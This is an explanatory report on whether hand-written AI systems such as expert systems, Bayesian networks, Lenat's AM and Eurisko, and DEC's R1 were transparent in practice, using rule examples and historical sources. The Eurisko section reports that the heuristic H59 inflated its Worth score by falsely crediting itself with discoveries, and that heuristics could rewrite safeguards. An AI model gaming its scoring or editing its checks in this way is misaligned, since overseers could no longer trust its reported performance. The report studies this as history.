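# Whether large hand-written AI systems were ever transparent in practice

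## What transparency means and why hand-written AI was expected to have it

A hand-written AI system is a program whose rules, facts and procedures people typed in. In a neural network, a training process uses data to set the numbers that determine what the network computes. Hand-written programs dominated the first decades of AI research, and many people expected them to stay open to inspection however capable they became. They reasoned that because people had written every line, someone could read the whole program and know what the machine would do. Whether that was true of the large systems people built depends a good deal on what "understanding a program" means, because a person can understand a program in one way but not in another.

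### Rules and weights

The best-known hand-written systems are expert systems, programs that do a specialist's task by applying rules their builders collected from specialists. A rule is an if-then statement that the program applies when its conditions match the current data. The stored collection of facts and rules is the knowledge base, and a single fact or rule in it, written in a formal language, is an assertion. A separate program, the inference engine, selects and combines facts and rules to reach conclusions. Here is an invented knowledge base of two rules for diagnosing cars:

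```
Rule 1: IF the engine does not turn over AND the headlights are dim
        THEN the battery is flat.
Rule 2: IF the battery is flat AND the battery is new
        THEN test the alternator.
```

Suppose a mechanic types in that the engine does not turn over, the headlights are dim and the battery is new. The inference engine compares these facts with the conditions of both rules and finds that only Rule 1 matches. It adds "the battery is flat" to the facts and checks the rules again. Now Rule 2 matches, and the program recommends testing the alternator. Neither rule mentions the other, and they connect only because Rule 1 produces a fact that Rule 2 needs.

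Neural network weights look nothing like this, or at least not for long. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, explains them with the perceptron, a very simple early network that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs one if the sum passes a threshold and zero if it does not. Give "engine does not turn over" a weight of 0.7 and "headlights are dim" a weight of 0.6, set the threshold at 1.0, and the perceptron outputs one only when both are true. That is Rule 1 again, in numbers, and a patient reader can see it. In a deep network, though, most units take their inputs from other units, and those inputs have no names. A few of the weights might read:

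```
0.412   -1.873   0.096   -0.554   1.207
```

Nobody can say what the individual weights in a neural network mean. Creel notes that someone with the weights and an image could trace every unit's response through a smaller network and still not know why it classified the image correctly, or how much each unit contributed. The individual parts of hand-written systems are therefore much easier to understand. The dispute is over how far this advantage extends to the system as a whole.

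### Four tests

People have used "transparent" to mean at least four different things. *Local readability* means that a person can read one rule, assertion or function and say what it states. *Traceability* means that after a run, a person can see which parts produced the output, and in what order. *Predictability*, which is more demanding, means that a person who has studied the system can say what it will do on untried inputs. *Verifiability* means that someone can prove or mechanically check a stated property of the system, whether or not anyone understands the whole.

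Even a tiny program can pass some of these tests and fail others. In *Why Programming Is a Good Medium for Expressing Poorly Understood and Sloppily-Formulated Ideas* (1967), the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky printed an eight-line program for square roots that he attributed to Isaac Newton. The program starts with the guess R = 1. It divides the input X by R, averages the quotient with R, and makes that average the new R. It repeats these steps until R squared is within 0.001 of X. Every line is readable, and a run is easy to trace. For X = 2, the guesses are 1, 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.4142, and then the loop stops.

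Will it always stop, though, and with a good answer? That takes a mathematical analysis, and until someone has done one, Minsky wrote, the program expresses "a useful but poorly understood idea". For positive X the analysis is short. The average of R and X/R can never fall below the square root of X, so after one pass R sits at or above the root, and each further pass cuts the remaining distance at least in half. For X = −2 the loop runs forever, because no square comes within 0.001 of −2. No single line shows this. (The listing in the revised version of the essay also ends by printing V, the leftover difference between X and R squared, where it ought to print R. The slip may be a copyist's. As it stands, the program prints a number close to zero for every positive input it finishes with.)

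The results of these tests differ more as a system grows. A decision tree, for example, sorts cases by one yes-or-no question after another. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, pointed out that the whole tree may grow much faster than the path any one case takes through it. A tree twenty questions deep can have over a million endpoints, so a person who can follow one case through it still couldn't keep all the endpoints in mind.

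Lipton was writing about models that learn from data, but the terms apply fairly well to hand-written systems. A model has *decomposability* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, which is close to local readability. It has *simulatability* if a person can hold the entire model in mind at once, or can step through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. Simulatability provides both traceability and predictability, but only small systems have it. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the learning procedure. For instance, mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will converge to a unique solution. A program that doesn't learn has no exact equivalent, but verifiability is similar in spirit because it also offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on understanding the resulting system. Lipton denied that rule-based systems are intrinsically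 interpretable, arguing that an unwieldy list of rules could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

Creel, a philosopher of science, divides the subject differently. *Functional transparency* is knowing which algorithm the program carries out. *Structural transparency* is knowing how the code carries it out. Creel insists that this takes more than being able to read the code, so local readability falls well short of it. *Run transparency* is knowing how the program ran on one occasion, with particular hardware and data. Traceability covers only the program's own steps. Tracing those steps would not reveal that cosmic rays had flipped bits in the detectors of a balloon-borne telescope, which is one of Creel's examples. Predictability draws on both functional and structural knowledge, and verifiability has no direct counterpart in the scheme.

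Creel's three forms can each exist without the others, and the argument for this applies directly to hand-written systems. The philosopher Paul Humphreys had proposed that a computation would become transparent if it were slowed down enough for a person to examine each step. Creel answers that for a long program this might take longer than a human lifetime, and even someone who finished might not see how the steps work together to produce the result. Being able to trace one path through a program also doesn't mean the others can be traced, since the easiest path to follow may be one that leads straight to an error message.

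Some of Creel's clearest cases of opacity come from code that people wrote. Modelers build up climate models over time by adding components for clouds, oceans or sea ice and then adjusting the whole model to accommodate them. The adjustments include "kludges", local fixes made to get the model to run rather than for any theoretical reason. A reader can see what a kludge does to a variable and still be unable to relate it to any account of the climate. With enough kludges, the model may no longer carry out the algorithm its makers would describe.

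### The common view, and its caveat

Luke Muehlhauser described this expectation in *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, published in 2013 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. He called it "one common view" rather than the field's consensus. The view is roughly as follows. Testing a system from outside gives some confidence that it will behave as intended, and inspecting its insides gives people further ways to check it. Logic-based systems are typically easier to inspect than statistical ones such as neural networks, but statistical systems are more widely used and often more capable. People who care about safety might therefore put extra effort into developing the transparent methods or making the opaque ones more transparent.

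The view has respectable reasons behind it. In a logic-based system, programmers write knowledge as logical statements, and the rules of the logic give each statement one precise meaning. MIRI quotes the researcher J. R. Galliers, who argued in 1988 that readers can examine a theory in this form for inconsistencies or for consequences the author did not intend. But Galliers was contrasting logic with ordinary computer code, in which the important properties are often "implicit properties of the entire system" and nobody can isolate the effect of one part. People write both by hand, so a hand-written system that mixes logical statements with ordinary procedures has at most part of this advantage.

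Margaret Boden, whom the article also quotes, asked programmers in 1977 to make their programs "intelligible and explicit", so that what was going on was not buried in the code. She evidently did not think that writing a program by hand guaranteed this. Others were more confident that hand-written AI was at least better than the alternatives. Blay Whitby wrote in 1996 that the safety problems of older, hand-written AI were "as nothing" next to those of neural networks and evolved programs. This hope has lasted. Cycorp advertises its hand-written knowledge base, Cyc, as auditable, and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky long placed hopes in AI that people would design and not merely train.

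Muehlhauser added a caveat about scale. A logical system of 200 rules might be more transparent than a Bayesian network (a diagram of variables and the probabilities that link them) of 200 nodes, but MIRI left open whether this would still be true with 100,000 rules and 100,000 nodes. It added that one can at least query the network about what it "believes" on some topic, which one can't necessarily do with the rules.

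Scale might matter so much because the number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of rules. At one rule a minute, a person can read 200 rules in an afternoon and 100,000 in about 42 working weeks. Checking each pair of rules to see whether one affects the other takes far longer. Two hundred rules make 19,900 pairs, but 100,000 make about five billion, which at one pair a minute would take some 9,500 years without a break. Most pairs in a real system don't interact, and good organization lets a reader skip nearly all of them, but then the transparency comes from the organization rather than from being able to read the rules.

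When Muehlhauser posted *Transparency in safety-critical systems* to a discussion forum, readers challenged the caveat. One doubted that transparency helps at all once a system is complex enough, and suggested building in layers with a check at each. Another objected that the remark about querying assumes the network has a node for exactly the thing one wants to ask about, whereas with logical rules one can at least ask what they prove. A third proposed defining transparency as the ability to write valid proofs about a system's behavior. That would reduce the four tests to verifiability, with the odd result that a system nobody could follow would count as transparent as long as the proofs were valid.

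One reply used quicksort, a standard sorting method, to show what access to a system's insides can reveal. In tests on a thousand large random lists, quicksort's running time will probably look fine, growing only a little faster than the length of the list. Random testing would very likely miss the rare lists on which the time grows with the square of the length, but someone who takes the code apart can construct one and use it to bring the system down.

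### Early doubts

Nearly fifty years before Muehlhauser's article, Minsky argued that people who write large programs do not know what those programs will do. He was disputing the belief that computers can do only what their programmers tell them, and he used the unpredictability of large programs as part of his case for their promise.

Minsky's main example is a question-answering program from Bertram Raphael's 1964 doctoral thesis at MIT. The program had to decide whether "has" means "owns" or "has as a part". Its full procedure is short. On reading "x has y", the program checks whether y is already known to be part of something and whether it is already known to be owned by something. If only one of these holds, the program picks that meaning. If neither holds, it requests more information. If both hold, it checks whether x belongs with the known owners or with the things known to have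 such parts, and requests more information if that doesn't settle the meaning.

A reader can take all this in within a minute, but predicting the program's answers also requires knowing everything typed so far. After it was told that a chain is part of a bicycle, the program interpreted "a power saw has a chain" to mean that the chain is part of the saw. The user then typed that John owns a chain. When the user later typed that a cuckoo clock has a chain, the program could not determine which meaning of "has" applied and requested a rephrasing, although its procedure had not changed.

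Minsky compared such a procedure to a small court, which other parts of the program consult when they meet an ambiguity. A large program has many courts, and each may consult others. The programmer wrote the principles that allow these consultations, but may have "only a very incomplete understanding" of when and where they will happen. The program is therefore no longer predictable in the sense used above, though it is still locally readable.

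Patching a program makes it harder to understand. Minsky describes PILOT, a system by Warren Teitelman that let a programmer add "advice" to an existing program. Teitelman was working on the puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on a bank where there are any missionaries. His first version allowed moves that broke this rule, so he added advice to reject a move if it left missionaries on both banks and the numbers of missionaries and cannibals on one bank were unequal. The advice is correct, but it takes a moment to see why. There are three of each in total, so if missionaries outnumber cannibals on one bank, cannibals outnumber missionaries on the other.

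Someone can add such a line without knowing much about the program it modifies. But earlier advice may already affect the same step, or cause the program to skip it, and then a missionary dies anyway. The programmer can either work through the whole program and repair it properly or add another line for the case that just failed. After enough of these quick repairs, Minsky wrote, the programmer can no longer predict the outcome and "begins to hope instead of know". He expected shared computers to make the problem worse, because several people would add advice independently and none of them would understand the whole program. "There isn't any one programmer," he concluded. Minsky said this was already true of "some big programs", but he did not name them or measure anything, so the essay is best read as an informed insider's testimony.

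His MIT colleague Joseph Weizenbaum drew a much darker conclusion. In an essay in *Partisan Review*, Weizenbaum (1975) described programmers who build without a plan and repair each failure by removing the visible symptom. Since they have no general theory of the whole system, they can discover how its parts influence one another "only piecemeal and by experiment". He calls the interactions "virtually fortuitous" and says that any change makes some part collapse. The essay describes one type of programmer, the compulsive programmer, and doesn't show that all large programs are like this. But Weizenbaum took up the theme more broadly in chapter 9 of his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), which quotes Minsky's passage about hoping and knowing. Like Minsky, he rejected the idea that a computer does only what it is told. The book calls that truism "to say the least, problematical"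 (quoted in the trade magazine *Computers and People*, 1976), because there are many ways to tell a computer something.

Bruce Buchanan of Stanford, an expert-system researcher who had helped to build the chemistry program DENDRAL, quickly replied to Weizenbaum and conceded the main point of chapter 9. In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, Buchanan (1976) wrote that programs are hard to understand and that this is "a great shortcoming, but not one that has escaped notice". His remedy was a program that can display its line of reasoning from problem to solution and answer questions about its assumptions and methods, so that a manager or physician could judge the output and overrule it. This is a good answer to Weizenbaum's worry that people were handing decisions to machines whose grounds nobody could see. But a display of reasoning gives traceability one case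 at a time and after the fact, so it helps less with his other worry, the lack of predictability for a programmer who changes one part and cannot tell what else will break.

In *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, a 1980 MIT master's thesis, Ronni Rosenberg, a student of Weizenbaum's, argued that whether a system is incomprehensible depends on who is using it and for what. Rosenberg denied that incomprehensibility is a property of a system in the way that color is a property of an orange. An airline reservation system may be clear to the clerks who work with it every day and baffling to the analysts who have to modify it. A claim that some system "was understandable" therefore means little unless one adds to whom and for what purpose.

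Rosenberg also explained how a very large system might escape the problem. MACSYMA, a program for solving calculus problems, was huge, and most of its users knew nothing of its code. They still understood it well enough because they knew the mathematics and could check its answer against the theory when it made a mistake. The theory of mass spectrometry played the same role for DENDRAL. By 1979 Weizenbaum himself was saying that even huge systems can be comprehensible if they are models of very robust theories, and Rosenberg quotes him with approval. This is only a partial solution, because a user who knows the theory can recognize a wrong answer, but a programmer can't use the theory to find which line to change. It also requires a very strong theory, and rules of thumb collected from specialists seldom come with one.

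## Whether readable names show what a program does

Minsky and Weizenbaum doubted that anyone could predict a large program, but mostly took local readability for granted. Local readability depends heavily on names. In the car example, a reader understands "the battery is flat" because they know English and something about batteries. The inference engine only matches strings, so a nonsense string would work just as well if it appeared in both rules. Some of what a reader seems to learn from a rule is therefore knowledge they already had, which the program may not contain at all.

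### A network with its names removed

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, illustrated this with a small Bayesian network of the kind found in the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The season affects whether it rains and whether a sprinkler runs. Either one can wet the pavement, and wet pavement can be slippery:

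```
SEASON    -> RAIN, SPRINKLER
RAIN      -> WET
SPRINKLER -> WET
WET       -> SLIPPERY
```

The probabilities used to run the network are invented. Half the days are in summer and half in winter. It rains on 10% of summer days and 60% of winter days. The sprinkler runs on 50% of summer days and 10% of winter days, whether or not it rains. The pavement is wet exactly when it rains or the sprinkler runs, and it is slippery 80% of the time when wet and never when dry.

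Before any observation, the probability of rain is the average of 10% and 60%, or 35%. If a user enters that the pavement is slippery, the probability rises to about 59%. The pavement is wet on 59.5% of all days and slippery on 80% of those, or 47.6% of all days. Days that are both rainy and slippery make up 28% of all days, and 28 divided by 47.6 is about 59%. If the user then enters that the sprinkler was running, the probability of rain drops to about 18%, because the sprinkler already accounts for the slippery pavement. These results agree with common sense, which can make the network seem to understand something about weather.

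Here is the same network with random strings for names:

```
XQ41 -> BD07, KV93
BD07 -> ZM55
KV93 -> ZM55
ZM55 -> RT18
```

The probability of BD07 is 35%. It rises to 59% when RT18 is true and falls to 18% when KV93 is true as well. Every multiplication and division is the same as before.

A reader can still work out that BD07 and KV93 both depend on XQ41, and that either one is enough to make ZM55 true. Once RT18 is known, evidence for KV93 counts against BD07, so the two are competing explanations of one effect. But the reader can't tell from the network that the effect is slippery pavement. Wentworth pointed out that the same mathematics could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, which both affect a person's sleep, which in turn affects the next day's productivity.

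Readable names do help a program's users. Without them, a person who sees rain and wants to enter it has to know that BD07 is the string to set. Names also help readers find mistakes. If a programmer had accidentally swapped RAIN and SPRINKLER throughout, the arithmetic would be the same, but the listing would show the sprinkler running on 60% of winter days. A reader who knows that sprinklers are rarely used in winter could notice the error, but not if the variables were called BD07 and KV93.

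### Wishful mnemonics

AI researchers had been warning one another about names for decades. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher who thought his field had become too defensive toward its critics, attacked "wishful mnemonics" in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976). These are names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL that programmers give to parts of a program without showing that the parts deserve them. A programmer who calls the main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what the program was supposed to demonstrate. McDermott advised calling the loop something like G0034 and then seeing whether anybody could still be convinced that it did some part of understanding.

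This is the same renaming test, but it exposes a worse problem. The name RAIN can refer to the wrong thing, as it does after the swap. The name UNDERSTAND can also suggest that a piece of code has an ability it lacks, and a reader who trusts the name may never check whether the code has it.

Wentworth argued that people think logic and probability models are easy to interpret because they read the labels, which don't affect what the model computes. A node labeled "tree" might not track trees at all. He accepted the objection that a causal model was never meant to connect its labels to the world, but replied that making this connection is what interpretability research is for. Researchers who find a neuron that responds reliably to trees have learned what that neuron stands for. The equivalent task for a Bayesian network is to remove the names and work out what each node stands for, and he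 thought people were no better at this than at interpreting neurons. He suggested it was lucky that neural networks were winning, because their lack of labels at least makes people's ignorance obvious.

Wentworth is right that the mathematics doesn't depend on the labels, but one reply to the post explains why his argument is weaker against hand-written systems. An engineer could decide in advance what each neuron in a network should stand for and choose the weights to match, and that network would be readable too. Deep learning is hard to interpret because the weights are learned. In a hand-written program, somebody usually chose the meaning first and wrote the contents to fit it. The name is then a record of what the author intended, and a reader can compare the contents with it.

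Another reader made the related point that if a name and its contents no longer match because a person made a mistake, the mismatch should be easier to fix than one produced by an opaque labeling process. The reply was that this comparison is unfair, because no one can hand-code a model that solves the problems deep learning solves. A model that could solve them would have to be generated automatically, and its developers would lose this advantage. That may well be true, but it concerns what hand-written systems can do and does not refute the claim about their names.

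The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thought the post was right but its title too strong, and he proposed "Logic / Probability / Etc. Systems can be giant inscrutable messes too" as a more defensible one. In his review, he compared a probabilistic program that needs M unlabeled parameters to solve a problem with a neural network that needs N. He argued that if M is 5 and N is 5,000, the probabilistic program is obviously more interpretable. If M is a trillion and N a quadrillion, it may be more interpretable in some literal sense, but he thought that basically neither is interpretable.

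The five-node network supports his point. A reader who has the five names but doesn't know which node each belongs to can assign them in 120 ways. The arrows rule out all but two, which differ only in which middle node is rain and which is the sprinkler, and local weather records would probably show which is which. With 5,000 nodes, the number of possible assignments has more than 16,000 digits. The arrows would rule out most of them, but the reader would also have to know what to look for, and usually no one has a list of the right names.

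Other replies defended the value of structure, which renaming doesn't change. One commenter said that if researchers found a neural network doing Bayesian inference on a large network of nodes, they would count it as enormous progress, even if they couldn't tell what the nodes meant. People who build a Bayesian network have that knowledge from the start. Wentworth partly accepted this. In this report's terms, a reader may be able to trace how a system reached a conclusion without knowing what the conclusion is about.

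A researcher in probabilistic programming (writing probability models as programs) went further and named three large programs as more interpretable than learned models: the Unity game engine, Pixar's light simulator RenderMan, and the epidemic simulator GLEAMviz. The researcher granted that they may be too complex for any one person to understand. These are much better examples than a sprinkler, since people wrote them and use them for serious work. But the researcher's comment includes no evidence of how well developers can predict what these programs do.

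### AM and the concept called "Numbers"

Douglas Lenat's programs AM and Eurisko are good test cases for whether readable names show what a program does. Both were small compared with later systems such as Cyc, whose builders had to invent a far larger vocabulary. Lenat wrote most of the code himself and described both programs at length, so they should have been among the easiest AI programs to understand.

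In his Stanford doctoral thesis, *AM*, Lenat (1976) described a program of the same name that looks for interesting mathematics. It started with about a hundred incomplete concepts from elementary set theory, such as union, and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb in if-then form. The heuristics proposed small tasks, which the program ranked on an agenda. According to Lenat's *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics*, AM rediscovered hundreds of common concepts and theorems in an hour, including the natural numbers, arithmetic and unique factorization (the theorem that every whole number above one is a product of primes in exactly one way).

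After partly reimplementing both programs, Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, reconstructed how AM, which started with sets, arrived at numbers. Lenat had given AM a test for whether two lists are equal, and AM loosened it into a test for whether two lists are the same size. A heuristic named CANONIZE then looked for a way to turn any two lists of the same size into equal lists, and found that replacing every element with the symbol T worked. For example, the lists (cat dog owl) and (red green blue) both become (T T T). This gave AM a new concept, BAGS-OF-Ts, which Lenat named "Numbers".

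"Numbers" was a reasonable name, since joining (T T) to (T T T) gives five Ts, and AM could go on to define addition. But Haase noted that Lenat had supplied the connection between these strings of Ts and the idea of number. He granted that this complaint might seem merely philosophical, but he also gave a practical one. CANONIZE, which AM used only once, recognized just a handful of simple changes to lists, such as adding or reordering elements, and could do nothing further with the concept it had produced. A mathematician who reads "Numbers" expects to be able to go on to remainders or fractions, as Haase hoped his own program Cyrano would, but AM's version of the concept gave it no way to reach them.

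In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat also attached little significance to AM's discovery of arithmetic, because AM already had the concept of a bag, a collection that allows repeats. Bags are the natural way to represent the inputs to arithmetic operations, so Lenat had built much of the discovery into AM's starting concepts.

### Whether the thesis described the program

Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology*, compared Lenat's general account of AM with the detailed rules he had printed. In the general account, AM repeatedly took the top task from its agenda and tried to carry it out, while separate heuristics supplied the intelligence. Ritchie and Hanna found that some heuristics were mixed up with the code that controlled what happened next, and some had conditions that depended on the history of the run. Several English versions of the heuristics used terms that Lenat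 had not defined, so a reader could not tell, for instance, when two expressions counted as "structurally similar". Another heuristic raised the priority of anything the user had recently mentioned, so a user with good mathematical taste could steer the program. Ritchie and Hanna thought that much of the real discovery might lie in procedures Lenat had left unexplained.

Lenat conceded most of the details. He had often combined several heuristics that worked together into a single rule, so AM had about 150 rules, some of them very big, where the thesis listed 243. He stood by his account of the control structure and said that the complicated parts were in the rules. He also pointed out that his critics had correctly guessed the answers to several of their own puzzles, which suggests that a careful outsider could reconstruct a good deal. But he agreed that some of the passages they found obscure,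 about writing and testing tiny programs in Lisp, the programming language he used, were central to how AM worked.

By then Lenat had a new explanation of AM's success. AM defined each concept with a short piece of Lisp that tested whether something was an example of it. The definition of SetOfSets checked that a thing was a set and that all its elements were sets. AM could replace "Set" with "List" in this code and use the result as the definition of a broader concept, which often made sense. Lenat concluded that AM had been exploring "small Lisp predicates", or short true-or-false tests, and not really mathematics, and that it did well because common mathematical ideas happen to have short definitions in Lisp. As AM ran, the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and changing them produced fewer useful results.

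Lenat and the computer scientist John Seely Brown then asked where the meaning of AM's concepts lay. They conceded that any program that generates enough short pieces of Lisp will produce some that an observer can read as sophisticated mathematics. They found this interesting in itself and suggested looking for other languages in which short expressions are often useful.

AM's heuristics read like a mathematician's advice, so they drew attention. The fit between Lisp and mathematics was not named in the program or mentioned in any rule. Although Lenat wrote AM, he took several years to see how much its success owed to that fit, and even then his explanation was mostly informed judgment. The machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich called AM "a methodological failure of AI" because no one had run follow-up studies to find out why it succeeded and failed. Haase was more favorable and considered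 Lenat's attempts to explain AM's problems a novelty in a field that usually stopped examining its programs after a few impressive examples.

### Eurisko's more careful names

Eurisko, AM's successor, was meant to discover new heuristics as well as new concepts. By then Lenat was paying close attention to what names meant, and he listed six possible meanings of the entry "Size(Ships) = Large", including that every ship is large, that a ship is large unless stated otherwise, that there are many ships, and that Eurisko's data about ships take up a lot of memory. He gave these meanings separate places in the program. For example, the entry for a weapon called EnergyGun had a Worth of 100 on a scale from 0 to 1,000, because energy guns were of little use on ships, and a MyWorth of 400 on the same scale, because the entry itself had been somewhat more useful to Eurisko. A reader who missed the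 prefix "My" would take the 400 as a rating of the weapon.

Lenat also found a way for Eurisko to check whether some parts of it worked as their names implied. Each heuristic had a quick test called IfPotentiallyRelevant and a slower, more thorough one called IfTrulyRelevant. Eurisko recorded how long each took. If the supposedly quick test was slower, other rules could detect and correct the problem. This had happened many times with heuristics that Eurisko had generated. The check covered only speed, so it could not establish that a heuristic was relevant.

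To a reader, "Worth" meant usefulness, but in Eurisko it was a number that went up when a heuristic received credit for valuable discoveries. H59, one of the first heuristics that Eurisko generated, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat and his colleagues examined it with some excitement and couldn't see what was so good about it. They watched it run and eventually found that whenever Eurisko made a new conjecture with a high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. It was receiving credit for discoveries it hadn't made.

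No person had written H59, so it is not evidence about purely hand-written rules. But people had written and named the scoring system, and they did not foresee this way of raising a score. The researchers could not explain H59's success just by reading it and had to trace what it did. Similar tricks were also hard to prevent because the heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code and could have changed any safeguard. Lenat eventually put a small part of the program where the heuristics could not modify it.

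Ordinary programming words could also be ambiguous. Eurisko modified pieces of Lisp, including tests built with AND, and could generalize a test by deleting one of its conditions. This often caused errors. Lisp evaluates the parts of an AND in order and stops at the first false one, so programmers sometimes put a safety check first to protect the step after it. Eurisko eventually produced a heuristic that distinguished an AND whose parts must run in sequence from one whose parts could run at the same time. Both use the same word, so a reader has to work out which is meant.

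Eurisko's most famous success depended on ignoring what words suggest. In 1981 Lenat entered a national tournament of the space-combat game Traveller with a fleet Eurisko had designed, and the fleet won. The rules ran to over a hundred pages of readable English. Under one rule, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100 and 82 became 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed a crew of 99 and put 101 people on board. The first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship. Lenat thought that most human players had relied on what would be sensible in real life, while Eurisko, which had no common sense, used the rules as written. The players could read the crew rule, but thinking about real crews didn't help them find the loophole.

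Eurisko's heuristics were also readable partly because Lenat helped select them. During the Traveller work, he reviewed the results about every twelve hours of machine time, usually in the morning after an overnight run. He removed heuristics he thought invalid and rewarded those he "understood and liked". He credited the victory about 60% to himself and 40% to Eurisko. Heuristics that worked well but made no sense to him would have been at a disadvantage, so the surviving collection was probably easier to read than what Eurisko would have produced alone.

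### The recovered code

For decades outsiders had to rely mainly on Lenat's accounts of AM and Eurisko. In November 2023 a programmer searched for file names that Lenat had printed in his thesis and found the code in an archive of Stanford files. A password had protected Lenat's files until his death that year. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame described the code as dense and often uncommented. The AM files had their own area, but the Eurisko files were harder to identify. White_Flame doubted that anyone would extend the code without redesigning it completely. Another programmer nevertheless got Eurisko running in a revived version of its original Lisp system "with almost no changes".

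The Logic Theorist, an even older program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon presented in the 1950s, proved theorems in symbolic logic. For *Executable Archaeology*, Shrager (2026) wrote a modern interpreter for its obsolete programming language and ran the program from a 1963 listing, with more than 99% of the code unchanged. Shrager argues that published descriptions are not enough to understand early AI programs fully, and the dispute over AM's 243 rules supports this. With AM's recovered code, someone could look up how the program measured "structurally similar" and rerun it with individual heuristics removed. No one appears to have published such a study of AM or Eurisko.

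## How rules interact and what maintaining expert systems was like

AM and Eurisko were mostly the work of one person and had hardly any other users. Expert systems in companies and hospitals are a better test of how useful readable rules are, because people who had not written the original rules had to keep changing them for years while others relied on the results. Many of their difficulties came from how a program chooses between rules when several match at once, which happens often in a program with hundreds of rules. The car example avoided this problem because its two rules ran one after the other.

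### The rule cycle

As in the car example, the inference engine matches rules to the current facts, applies one, and repeats until no rule matches. When several rules match, it first selects one, a step programmers call *conflict resolution*. Applying a rule may change or remove facts as well as add them, so a rule that matched on one cycle may not match on the next.

Here are three invented rules for fitting parts into a computer cabinet:

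```
Rule 1: IF a disk drive is waiting AND the main cabinet has a free slot
        THEN put the disk drive in the slot.
Rule 2: IF a tape drive is waiting AND the main cabinet has a free slot
        THEN put the tape drive in the slot.
Rule 3: IF a disk drive is waiting AND the main cabinet has no free slot
        THEN add a second cabinet and put the disk drive in it.
```

The main cabinet has one free slot. A clerk types in an order for a disk drive and then a tape drive. Suppose the inference engine picks the matching rule with the most conditions and breaks ties by picking the one that uses the newest fact. Rules 1 and 2 both match, with two conditions each. The tape drive is the newer fact, so the engine applies Rule 2 and the tape drive takes the slot. On the next cycle only Rule 3 matches, so the program adds a second cabinet for the disk drive and stops with every part in place.

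An engineer now points out that a disk drive with the operating system on it belongs in the main cabinet, so a programmer adds a fourth rule:

```
Rule 4: IF a disk drive is waiting AND it holds the operating system
        AND the main cabinet has a free slot
        THEN put the disk drive in the slot.
```

The clerk enters the same order again, but this time the disk drive holds the operating system. Rules 1, 2 and 4 match, and the engine picks Rule 4 because it has three conditions. The slot is now full, and no rule covers a tape drive without a slot. The program stops and leaves the tape drive out, although Rule 4 is correct and doesn't mention tape drives.

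Changing how the engine chooses a rule can cause the same failure. If the engine breaks ties in favor of the oldest fact, the original three rules put the disk drive in the slot and leave the tape drive out. If the engine ignores the number of conditions and always uses the newest fact, all four rules place everything, but the disk drive ends up in the second cabinet and the engineer's advice has no effect.

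The underlying mistake is that nobody wrote a rule for a tape drive without a slot. This mistake was there from the start, but the original order of choices happened to hide it. A reader who checked each of the four rules separately would have found nothing wrong.

Both preferences in the example are standard. The University of Hamburg's lecture notes, *Pattern-directed Inference Systems*, explain that an engine that favors recent data works on new facts first. In *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support*, Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal (1987) discussed a program that turned astronomers' observing proposals into the detailed parameters that schedulers needed. They noted that developers using OPS5, a common rule language, could only choose between two built-in strategies for conflict resolution. They also pointed out that rules that share data are coupled.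 In the cabinet example, the free slot couples Rules 1 and 2, even though neither refers to the other.

### R1 and its first tests

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a computer manufacturer, let customers choose from a long list of parts, so most of its orders were for one-of-a-kind machines. Someone had to check that the parts would work together, add whatever the customer had forgotten, and draw diagrams showing technicians where everything went. DEC tried three times to automate this and failed each time. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, partly blamed standard programming methods, which made it hard to understand how the pieces of a program interacted and to change them as people learned more about the task. The fourth attempt, R1, used rules, which were supposed to make both easier.

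John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University (not the Drew McDermott who attacked wishful mnemonics) began work on R1 in December 1978. He wrote it in OPS4, a forerunner of OPS5 whose engine checks every rule on every cycle. In *The Formative Years* (1981), he said it often made no difference which matching rule R1 applied, but that the program relied heavily on a preference for special cases. If one rule used all the facts that another used, plus others, OPS4 chose the first. This test is stricter than counting conditions. It would put Rule 4 ahead of Rule 1 in the cabinet example but would not settle the choice between Rule 4 and Rule 2.

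McDermott published a few of R1's rules in English. One applies when R1 is placing modules in backplanes (boards with slots for them), has picked a module that connects terminals, has not yet given it any panel space, and has found a backplane with enough free slots. R1 then turns to checking the panel space. Anyone who knew the hardware could follow this rule on its own.

Some conditions controlled when a rule could run rather than describing hardware. The University of Auckland reproduced another of the program's rules, about fitting a disk into a cabinet, with comments explaining its conditions. The first condition requires that the current step involve mounting options in containers. According to the comment, it picks out the group of rules that can run at that point, but it looks just like the conditions that describe equipment. The medical program MYCIN also mixed its strategy into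 its rules, which mattered a great deal when people tried to use them as explanations.

McDermott was initially wrong about how R1 would solve problems. He expected some rules to propose steps and others to test them and reject the bad ones, so he gave each group a rule for testing whether its subtask was finished. In the first version, these rules tested almost nothing. Their conditions were so general that R1, which preferred special cases, ran them only after every other applicable rule in the group. McDermott assumed that he would have to replace them with real tests as the program grew, but he never did. R1 usually had enough information to choose an acceptable step the first time, and when no other rule in a group matched, the subtask was done. R1 therefore relied on conflict resolution to determine when to move on, which nobody could have learned from the text of a single rule.

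The first version had about 250 rules and could configure simple orders. McDermott guessed that it contained about half the knowledge it needed. Five months later the system had about 750 rules, and he noted with some surprise that special situations had taken twice as much knowledge as the basic task.

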